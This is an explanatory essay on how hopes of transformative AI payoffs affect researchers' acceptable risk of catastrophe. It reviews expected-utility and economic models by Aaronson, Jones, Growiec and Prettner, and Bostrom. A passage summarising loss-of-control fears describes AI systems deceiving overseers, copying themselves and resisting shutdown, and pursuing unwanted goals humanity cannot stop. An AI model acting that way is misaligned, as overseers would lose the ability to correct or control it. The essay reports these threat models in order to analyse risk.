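# How expected transformative payoffs shape AI researchers' tolerance for catastrophic risk

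## What does it mean to tolerate a risk of catastrophe?

Many of the people building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hope it will end disease and scarcity, and many of them also think it has a real chance of killing everyone. Whether the hope makes them more willing to take that risk matters because a company that accepts more danger can move faster than one that accepts less. Researchers have approached the question through decision theory, surveys, the psychology of risk, research on religious movements and mathematical models of competitive races. All of this work depends on distinguishing the probability a person assigns to a catastrophe from the highest probability that person would accept.

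Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, saw readers lose that distinction in 2023. He was working on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and critics kept telling him that the company was risking the future of humanity. That February, in *Should GPT exist?*, he explained why he did not want to shut the technology down. Much of his answer was curiosity. He thought an AI clever enough to be frightening would also be clever enough to settle the great open problems of mathematics and physics. He then defined a person's "Faust parameter", named after the scholar of German legend who trades his soul for knowledge. It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02,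 or one in fifty.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could leave survivors, as in a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The blog Slate Star Codex, in a review of the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, gives a similar definition, covering disasters that might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its potential.

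Aaronson had not said how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, but some readers took his 0.02 as a forecast that the chance was 2%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, nearly made the same mistake. He understood the Faust parameter and said his own would be substantially higher. He would happily go ahead, with care, if the danger were under 2%. But he believed it was much higher than that, and he complained that Aaronson never argued "why the risk is so low", though the post had not estimated the risk.

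In early March, Aaronson corrected the record and then supplied the missing forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central role in saving humanity. This was a little confusing because he had now given about 2% both as the risk he would accept and as the risk he expected. The two figures also covered slightly different events, since the forecast was for extinction alone. Later that month, the blogger Scott Alexander listed well-known people's estimates in a post that the SSC Podcast (2023) carried. Aaronson's 2% was at the low end, just below the philosopher Will MacAskill's 3%, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate was at the high end, above 90%.

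Alexander was collecting people's estimated risk, the probability each person gives to catastrophe from AI. People in the field often call it p(doom). It is a degree of belief, and often a rough one. In *On being wrong about AI*, from December 2023, Aaronson joked that he had reached his 2% by taking the geometric mean of the 50% his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1% everyone else would. More seriously, he argued that the answer depends on how doom is defined. By then he was applying the 2% to one classic scenario, in which an AI with a single alien goal destroys humanity in pursuit of it. He gave a much higher probability to a catastrophe in which AI was one cause among several, such as a nuclear war caused by mistakes of both leaders and machines.

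Acceptable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for a stated benefit. The Faust parameter is the acceptable risk when that benefit is knowledge. An acceptable risk means little unless the benefit is specified, because someone who would accept a 2% risk for a theory of quantum gravity might accept a larger one for an end to cancer, or none for a richer economy.

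People differ as much over the value of success as they do over the danger. One reader who commented on Aaronson's February post could not see why anyone would want a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. This reader wrote that the point of such puzzles is to solve them, and that a world in which AI had taken over the work would leave people as pets or parasites. For someone who feels that way, even the good outcome is a loss, and there is no reason to accept any risk for it. Another early reader accepted Aaronson's 0.02 as the highest acceptable risk, but argued that no reasonable person could put the danger below 0.3, so the work should stop by Aaronson's own standard. This reader was right to compare the two numbers, because the work should go ahead only if the estimated risk is lower than the acceptable risk.

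### Weighing a gamble

Decision theorists have a standard way to work out how much risk a benefit is worth. Suppose a driver can pay £6 for a car park or park for free on a street where she risks a £60 fine. She thinks the chance of a fine is 5%, so parking on the street would cost her £3 on average, which is less than the car park. If the chance were 10%, the two options would cost the same, and above 10% she should use the car park. Her estimated risk is therefore 5% and her acceptable risk is 10%. If the car park doubles its price to £12, her acceptable risk doubles to 20%, even though the chance of a fine hasn't changed.

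Pounds only approximate how much a loss matters to the driver. A driver who couldn't pay her rent after a £60 fine would suffer more from one fine than from ten £6 fees, so her acceptable risk is below 10%. Economists and philosophers therefore replace money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome is worth to the person choosing. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On the standard theory, a rational person picks the choice with the highest expected utility.

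People use the same calculation for extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers whether mathematicians should work on AI safety in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He reasons that if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, or one in every thousand of the more than eight billion people alive. Either everyone dies or nobody does, so no future contains those eight million survivors. The figure is an average over the possibilities, like the driver's £3.

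The method can also be used in reverse to work out what a Faust parameter of 0.02 implies. If carrying on as we are has a value of zero, a 98% chance of learning the answers balances a 2% chance of catastrophe when the catastrophe is 49 times as bad as the answers are good (0.98 divided by 0.02). Aaronson offered his number as a confession and did not do this calculation, so the 49 is not his estimate. The calculation also assumes that the world is safe if nobody takes the gamble, which he does not believe. Even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from nuclear war, runaway climate change or something else, at well over 2%. Anyone who thinks AI might help with those dangers has a further reason to accept some risk from it.

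### What developers hope for and what they fear

The largest hopes and the largest fears both concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Scientific progress depends on skilled thinking, and skilled thinkers are scarce. A company that had a superintelligent system could run many copies of it at once, at high speed. If such systems did the work of researchers, the hope goes, they could find cures for diseases that doctors cannot now treat, slow or reverse ageing, and make energy and goods so cheap that nobody need be poor. OpenAI's statement of early 2023, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, promised greater abundance, a much faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI described there as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".)

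The fears start from the same abilities. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* divides the fears into misuse, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which a system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. In the worst case, AI improves AI faster than people can follow. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to step in, sets out how control might fail. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, and that with present methods those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. A system that outmatches humanity in science, business and war would then pursue something people do not want, and they could not stop it. The paper predicts extinction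 if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's understanding.

Aaronson disputes the step about goals. He argues that learning tends to improve people's aims as well as their abilities, and he doubts that a machine could master all of moral philosophy without ever questioning a foolish goal. The two sides disagree about how large the risk is, but this doesn't tell us how much risk either would accept if they agreed on the odds.

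### Three ways hope could lead to risk-taking

The simplest possibility is that expecting a larger benefit raises the acceptable risk. A developer who expects an end to disease has more to gain than one who expects better office software, and on the expected-utility view should accept more danger to get it, as the driver does when the car park doubles its price. OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2023 statement, saying that because the upside of AGI "is so great", society should not stop its development forever. In that sentence, OpenAI rejected only a permanent halt and did not say what level of danger would be too high. The sentence therefore shows that OpenAI counts the upside as a reason to continue, but little about how much risk it would accept.

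Hope could also lower a person's estimate of the risk. A driver who badly wants to save the £6 may persuade herself that wardens never visit the street, and then sincerely say that she takes few chances. Aaronson's account of his own calm in March 2023 is somewhat similar. He wrote that bullies and school officials had made his childhood miserable because he was clever, and that he had built his life around admiring minds better than his own. A demand that he fear an AI "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart" sounded to him like taking the bullies' side. He called this his "emotional answer" to an emotional question. He also gave reasons for his 2% estimate, and we can't tell from the post whether the feeling influenced it.

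Hope may also have no effect at all. Someone who thinks AI will soon be extremely powerful has grounds to expect both wonderful and terrible things from it, while someone who thinks it will stay a modest tool has grounds for neither. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that any AI able to destroy the world would first have to be very impressive. His examples of what a frightening AI might prove were the Riemann hypothesis and P≠NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) reported that day in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. P≠NP is still open, though Aaronson thinks a proof could come at any time (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

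In 2023, Aaronson favoured going ahead with extreme caution. His hopes and fears both grew as the results arrived. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself had been wrong. By October, in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he was urging mathematicians and computer scientists to press the AI companies on pacing their progress and preventing a catastrophe. A higher estimate of the danger is enough to explain this change, even if his Faust parameter stayed the same.

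These explanations can all hold at once, even in one person, and we can't tell them apart by watching what developers do. A researcher who stays at an AI company may think the danger is small, think it is large but worth accepting, or find it unacceptable but stay because rivals would build the technology anyway. In 2026 some researchers said publicly that AI could kill everyone and kept working on it. Knowing whether the most hopeful people are also the most or least afraid would not help much either. Belief in AI's power would increase both hope and fear, while wishful thinking would make hopeful people less afraid, so a survey could find no pattern even if both effects were present.

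A better test would vary only the benefit. An experimenter could describe the same technology and the same evidence of danger to two groups, promise one group a much larger benefit, and ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is and what probability of catastrophe they would accept. If the larger promise raises only the probability they would accept, people are accepting more risk in exchange for a larger reward. If it lowers their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, hope is distorting their view of the danger. If it changes neither answer, any link between hope and fear outside the experiment is more likely to come from belief in AI's power.

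The answer affects what might change a developer's mind. Better evidence of danger should sway a developer whose hopes have led them to underestimate the risk, provided they are willing to look at it. It would do much less to sway one who already estimates the risk about right and thinks the potential payoff justifies it.

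## How much risk can a large payoff justify?

How much risk a payoff can justify depends partly on how good life already is, because a catastrophe would take that away too. Suppose a society can hold back and keep the status quo, or go ahead and get either success or catastrophe. Give catastrophe a utility of zero and measure everything else up from there. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead has an expected utility of (1 − p) times the value of success. Holding back has the value of the status quo. The two options are equally good when

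p = 1 − (value of the status quo ÷ value of success).

This is the break-even probability. For someone who maximises expected utility and has only these two options, it is also the acceptable risk.

If success would be twice as good as the status quo, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 50%. It rises to 90% if success would be ten times as good, and to 99% if it would be a hundred times as good.

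If utility has no upper limit, the break-even probability can approach 100%, and a large enough payoff would justify almost certain extinction. If utility is bounded, meaning it has an upper limit, the break-even probability has a limit below 100%. For example, if life today already has 90% of the highest possible utility, no success can justify a risk of extinction above 10%.

### Why a fortune may add little

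Most people would benefit more from their first £10,000 a year than from their tenth £10,000. Economists use a number called the risk aversion coefficient to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra pound becomes worth half as much to them if the coefficient is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

A coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility rises slowly but without limit. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total utility approaches a ceiling. Every coefficient above 1 produces such a ceiling.

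The difference matters a great deal for gambles. With logarithmic utility, you would accept a 50% chance of losing half your income for life if winning would more than double it. With a coefficient of 2, you would refuse the bet no matter how much you could win.

### How long to leave the AI running

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford growth economist Charles Jones applies these ideas to AI. He imagines a society that decides in advance how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount each year forever.

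The growth rate is an optimistic assumption about AI, since the American economy has grown about 2% a year per person for 150 years. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the trade-off.

He also needs to know how much people value staying alive. American estimates value a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that makes each year of life worth $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of about $40,000.

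One more year of AI would give the society 10% more consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption. That is an expected loss of 6% of consumption, so the extra year is worth it. But as people get richer, another pound matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss from another year of AI reaches 10%, equal to the gain, and the society should switch AI off.

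With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before that point. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is one in three. With a coefficient of 2, the value of life reaches the same point after consumption grows by only 57%.

| Risk aversion coefficient | Best length of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
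|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

These results assume an annual risk of 1%. If the annual risk is 2%, the loss from the first year of AI is equivalent to 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%, so the society should never switch it on, whichever of the three coefficients applies. Two people with logarithmic utility and the same values could therefore recommend 40 years of AI and none, respectively, because one puts the annual risk at 1% and the other at 2%.

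### A single gamble

Jones's one-in-three figure is lower than the break-even probability of catastrophe, which is 40% in his calibration. Utility in that calibration is 6 today and zero after a catastrophe. With logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption adds 4, so success is worth 10. The break-even probability is therefore 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

That is higher than 33% because Jones's society can choose when to stop. After 40 years of AI, its expected utility is two-thirds of 10, or about 6.7, compared with the 6 it started with. Each further year would lower expected utility. If the society carried on, its expected utility would be back to 6 by about year 95, when the total chance of extinction would be about 61%. A break-even probability is the risk at which a gamble stops being better than not gambling, so anyone who can choose how much risk to take should usually stop well below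 it.

With a coefficient of 2, utility in Jones's calibration cannot exceed 7, and life today is already at 6. Even infinite consumption therefore justifies a one-off risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With a coefficient of 3, the maximum utility is 6.5 and the limit on risk falls to about 8%.

Even these limits are too high if people would go on getting richer without AI. Jones allows for this in a second model, where society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and faces all the risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. People face a 1% chance of dying each year, and the model discounts later benefits by a further 1% a year. With a coefficient of 2, the highest risk worth taking for immediate infinite consumption falls to 7.1%, half the earlier limit, because ordinary growth would deliver half of the possible gain anyway.

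With the same coefficient, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of 4.9%, and infinite consumption raises that by only about two percentage points. With a coefficient of 3, the justified risk is 1.9% for 10% growth and 2.6% for infinite consumption. With a coefficient of 1.01, which is almost logarithmic, the figures are 35% and 93%. At exactly 1, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics works with coefficients above 1.

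### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. If AI halves the annual chance of dying, from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% for a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for a coefficient of 3.

In this model, an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year lived at the same standard, whereas a tenth car is worth much less than the first. It also makes no difference to the person who dies whether the cause was cancer or AI. Jones describes the two dangers as being "in the same units", so a large enough fall in one can make up for a rise in the other.

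Most of the jump comes from halving the death rate. In the original case, deaths and discounting together reduce the value of the future by 2% a year. With half the death rate, the reduction is 1.5% a year, which makes the future a third more valuable. If success is a third better than the status quo, the break-even probability is 25%. The rest of the jump comes from extra consumption.

Doubling people's lifespans adds only a third here because the model discounts the later years. In a simpler example without discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy could justify a risk of up to 50%. When he cuts the discount rate in the full model almost as far as the mathematics allows, the justifiable risk exceeds 90%. That result also depends on population growth, since the model keeps the birth rate constant while fewer people die.

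Without any medical gains, caring more about the future has the opposite effect. With a coefficient of 2, the same reduction in discounting lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of what people value lies in the future that they might lose. (Longer life is also the main benefit in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose results depend on whose lives count.)

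If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 or more, the prospect of AI ending scarcity justifies little risk. A believable prospect of AI ending disease and greatly lengthening lives could justify a great deal of risk, provided that people could not get the same treatments nearly as soon without the dangerous technology.

### How close is the ceiling?

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious result. They imagine an AI that takes over the running of the economy. If its goals match people's, consumption grows very fast for ever; if not, everyone dies immediately. In the alternative, AI never takes over and growth continues at 1.75% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when the future is discounted by 3% a year.

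| Risk aversion coefficient | If AI brings 5% growth | If AI brings 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 8.7% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0012% |

Assuming faster growth greatly raises the acceptable risk if the coefficient of risk aversion is 1 or below, but barely changes it if the coefficient is above 1. Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic, and at that value, with growth of 30% a year, they put the acceptable risk at 0.28%.

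This is far below Jones's figures, and the coefficient does not explain the gap. With a coefficient of 1.5, Jones's calibration would cap utility at 8, so infinite consumption could justify a risk of up to 25%, or somewhat less after allowing for ordinary growth. The gap comes from different assumptions about how good life is today. Jones sets utility so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, in line with American estimates. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 1.5, utility today is then about 99.5% of its maximum, so no amount of wealth could justify even a 0.5% risk.

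The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Few people behave as if that were true, so the 0.28% figure is probably much too low. The pattern in the table is more reliable than the numbers, because it follows from the ceiling itself.

The acceptable risk also depends on how heavily the future is discounted. In their main case, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept guaranteed extinction as long as it comes at least 196 years after the AI takes over. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing it is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Someone who cares about people born in the 23rd century as much as about people alive today would reject that trade-off.

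### Whose attitude to risk?

People who agree on the odds of a gamble can still disagree about whether it is worth taking. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption. With a coefficient of 2, a person who consumes half the American average would value a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption. At an annual risk of 2%, this person would want to run the AI for a while, but the average American would not.

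In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggested in 2024 that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He raised the possibility again in the slides for a 2025 talk, next to the one-in-three result for logarithmic utility. Growiec and Prettner go further, writing that the public appearances and careers of political leaders and AI company heads suggest that they have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk.

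Neither paper measures anyone's attitude to risk, so this is still a guess. If it is right, a developer with a coefficient of 1 could accept a risk several times higher than a member of the public with a coefficient of 2, even if they had the same hopes and the same estimate of the danger. The developer would also respond much more strongly to each new reason for optimism about growth.

A coefficient that economists have estimated from ordinary financial choices describes how people feel about having more or less to spend. Growiec and Prettner warn that it may be a poor guide to how people feel about extinction.

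### What the models take for granted

A ceiling on utility might not be fixed. Houlden (2024) relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post that extends Jones's paper. Even unlimited money could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone a thousand years ago, just as it cannot buy future inventions today. If AI brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, the ceiling may rise, and success could justify more risk than Jones's figures allow.

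Another assumption pushes the other way. In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that their view could lead to lower acceptable risks. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for treating the two differently. A population can recover from individual deaths by having children, but it cannot recover from extinction. (Some philosophers reject expected utility altogether for gambles as extreme as these.)

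The models also include no risk from holding back. If holding back is risky, the status quo is worth less and the break-even probability rises. Suppose there is a 5% chance of catastrophe without AI, and that successful AI would remove it. With a coefficient of 2, the highest risk that infinite consumption could justify in Jones's calibration rises from about 14% to about 19%. Growiec and Prettner doubt that this matters much, because they think the danger from AI is far greater than the other dangers it might remove.

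In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) question whether growth and survival conflict at all. They compare technological progress to a journey through a dangerous period. If the world will eventually become safe, moving faster means spending less time in danger. Stopping halfway would leave people in danger for ever. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the annual risk may rise at first and then fall.

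This argument is a serious objection to permanently stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker case for hurrying a particular dangerous invention. It assumes that all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. If most of the danger comes from building superintelligence, building it sooner may just mean taking the same risk earlier, and could leave less time to prepare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up has an uncertain effect on such dangers.

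### Waiting and paying for safety

Developers can delay a technology to make it safer, so a risk below the break-even probability can still be too high to take today. Suppose success is worth 10, the status quo is worth 6, catastrophe is worth 0 and the estimated risk is 30%. Going ahead now has an expected utility of 7, so it beats never building the technology. If a few years of safety research could cut the risk to 10%, going ahead later would have an expected utility of 9, and waiting would be better unless the delay itself reduced expected utility by more than 2.

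Houlden adds this option to Jones's first model. He first lets the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, which makes running it less attractive. In an almost logarithmic version of Jones's main case, the best length of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. He then considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI bringing growth of 30% a year. The pause helps only when extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, the harm from delay outweighs the added safety, and the value of the future falls by around 0.4%.

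Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, assuming that each year of waiting cuts the annual risk by 10% or 20%. His original results favoured long pauses in a few cases, including a 13-year pause that cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.27%, and no pause in the others. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made his code return solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed, so his earlier conclusion that a pause is rarely worthwhile no longer holds.

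All these results depend on how much safer a pause would make the technology, and nobody has measured that. Houlden stresses that a pause without investment in safety is unlikely to help.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that someone will build the technology and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000).

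How much of this money society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output each year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation uses a coefficient of 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

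Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about how large the risk is, how much of it spending could remove and how effective that spending would be. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending on safety research did little to reduce it.

The case for spending to reduce the risk also gets stronger as the hoped-for future gets better. In Jones's main case, if life after AI is worth $15 million per person instead of $10 million, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of output to 20.2%. Each reduction in risk is worth more when success is worth more. In the break-even calculation, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.1 to expected utility if success is worth 10, and 1 if success is worth 100. A developer who expects an enormous payoff may be right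 to accept more danger than other people would, but also has more reason to pay to reduce it. An AI company deciding for itself how much to spend will probably spend too little, since most of the people its safety work would protect are outside the company.

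## Does the answer depend on whose lives are counted?

Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent the lives of people who might have come later. Philosophers disagree about whether the second loss counts. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway matter, while on the impersonal view, the people who would exist only if humanity survives matter too. In one simple model, moving from the impersonal view to the person-affecting view raises the acceptable risk from about 1% to about 19%, with no change in the estimated danger.

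The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out what follows from each view in two papers published 23 years apart. In the first, he concludes that safety matters far more than speed. In the second, he finds that people alive today may do best by accepting a large risk fairly soon.

### Ten million years of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the potential lives lost through slow progress. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settling them is delayed.

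Bostrom concluded from this that anyone who wants to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would use up only 1% of a future lasting a billion years, whereas an existential catastrophe would destroy all of it. Cutting the probability of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

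The argument supports delaying superintelligence more than abandoning it. If humanity needed superintelligence to reach the stars, never building it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

He also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody alive would live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty or disease. If some of them might live long enough, they would have a reason to want faster progress, because they would miss the benefits if they died of old age first. They would have to weigh that risk against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

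### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts numbers on that trade-off. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", rather than to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

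His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. The break-even probability of killing everyone is therefore

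1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) = 97%.

This is the break-even formula from the previous section, with years of life in place of utility. If success left people with only 60 more years to live instead of 1,400, the break-even probability would be 33%. If those 60 years were twice as good as life today, it would be 67%. Jones's exception for longer lives rests on the same reasoning, though he discounts the later years.

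An average can hide how unequally the gains are shared. Suppose only one person in ten received the treatment and the rest still had 40 years left. Average life expectancy after success would be 176 years, and the break-even probability would still be 77%, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years.

### How long to wait for a better surgeon

A society could wait while researchers make superintelligence safer, just as a patient might postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available. But people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom therefore adds a launch date to the model.

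Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year. The first year of waiting removes five percentage points of risk, while about 2.5% of people die from other causes. That is a good trade. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it, and eventually another year costs more than it gains. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

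(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the annual death rate now (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after success (0.07%) and r is the rate at which the risk falls (about 10.5%, the continuous equivalent of 10% a year). This comes to about 19%, which the society reaches after 9.4 years.

Launching today at a 50% risk would still beat never launching, but waiting is better than either.

Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the technology safer quickly enough. With an initial risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1% a year. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years. At 90% a year, the best wait shortens to 1.7 years because researchers finish most of the work sooner. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful. With an initial risk of 99% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years.

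Bostrom then adds three more features to the model. The table shows the same case, with a 50% initial risk and progress of 10% a year, as he adds each one.

| What the model includes | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life and safety progress | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Plus discounting at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Plus life after success being twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
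| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting delays the launch because most of the extra years lie centuries away and count for much less, while the years that people would lose in a catastrophe come sooner and keep more of their value. A better quality of life after the launch brings it forward, since each year of waiting is spent in a worse world.

The effect of the discount rate also depends on how much life improves after success. If quality doesn't improve, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. Impatient people care less about distant centuries, which favors waiting, but they also want the better life to start soon, which favors going ahead.

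The last feature accounts for people valuing their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, even before discounting. This makes them more cautious, so they wait longer. Bostrom takes his risk aversion coefficient of 0.26 from studies of how people value longer lives. Jones uses much higher coefficients, from 1 to 3, for consumption. Without discounting, a person with a coefficient of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Bostrom says few people would take a 50% chance of death for the same reward, so anyone who finds a 40% chance almost as unacceptable should want a longer wait than the table shows.

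### Why a better utopia hardly changes the date

If a developer must choose between launching now and never launching, expecting a better life after success slightly raises the break-even probability of catastrophe. It is 97.1% if life after success is only as good as life today, 98.6% if it is twice as good and 99.7% if it is ten times as good.

The better life after success would be, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. In the same example, with discounting but without the diminishing value of extra years, the best wait is 6.7 years if life after success is twice as good as today. Bostrom's formula gives 4.1 years if it is ten times as good, and 3.6 years whether it is a hundred times as good or infinitely good.

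Once the future is good enough, life before the launch matters little compared with the chance of living to see a success. People can miss it by dying during the wait or in a failed launch, and a better future changes neither probability. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, no improvement in the quality of life can justify an immediate launch when the risk is above 34%. That limit drops to about 7% if research cuts the risk by 50% a year.

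Developers who already expect a long and much better life after success have almost no more reason to hurry if they come to expect an even better one. If they hurry because their hopes have grown, this model does not justify it unless they have also become more pessimistic about safety research or about how long people can wait.

### Hurrying, then pausing

So far, safety research has moved at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a system capable of becoming superintelligent but had not yet deployed it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again after they had solved the easier problems. He therefore sums up his advice roughly as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using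 it widely.

In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away, and launching it today would carry a 50% risk. The risk falls by 5% a year until the technology exists. It then falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two periods when the risk falls fastest, and the risk is 20% when it ends.

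Suppose developers could have the technology today instead of in five years. The best plan would be to pause for the same 1.3 years and then launch. The risk at launch would be higher, at 26%, because researchers would have lost five years of preparation. But about 12% of people would die during a five-year wait, so an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 68% to 72%.

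Launching five years sooner lowers humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 74%. Hurrying may still be worthwhile on the person-affecting view, because it saves people who would have died while waiting, but on the impersonal view six percentage points is an enormous increase in existential risk to accept for a gain of five years.

Bostrom made up the rates of safety progress to illustrate the argument, and nobody knows whether researchers would make such a burst of progress. Without it, developers would lose one of their two reasons to hurry, though people would still be dying in the meantime. Bostrom acknowledges that even a good plan for a pause could fail in practice.

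He also tests a version in which developers do not know how dangerous their system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, then learn more by running tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let developers launch sooner, and slightly raises the average risk. Testing makes people better off in every scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but only if developers are willing to wait when the results are bad.

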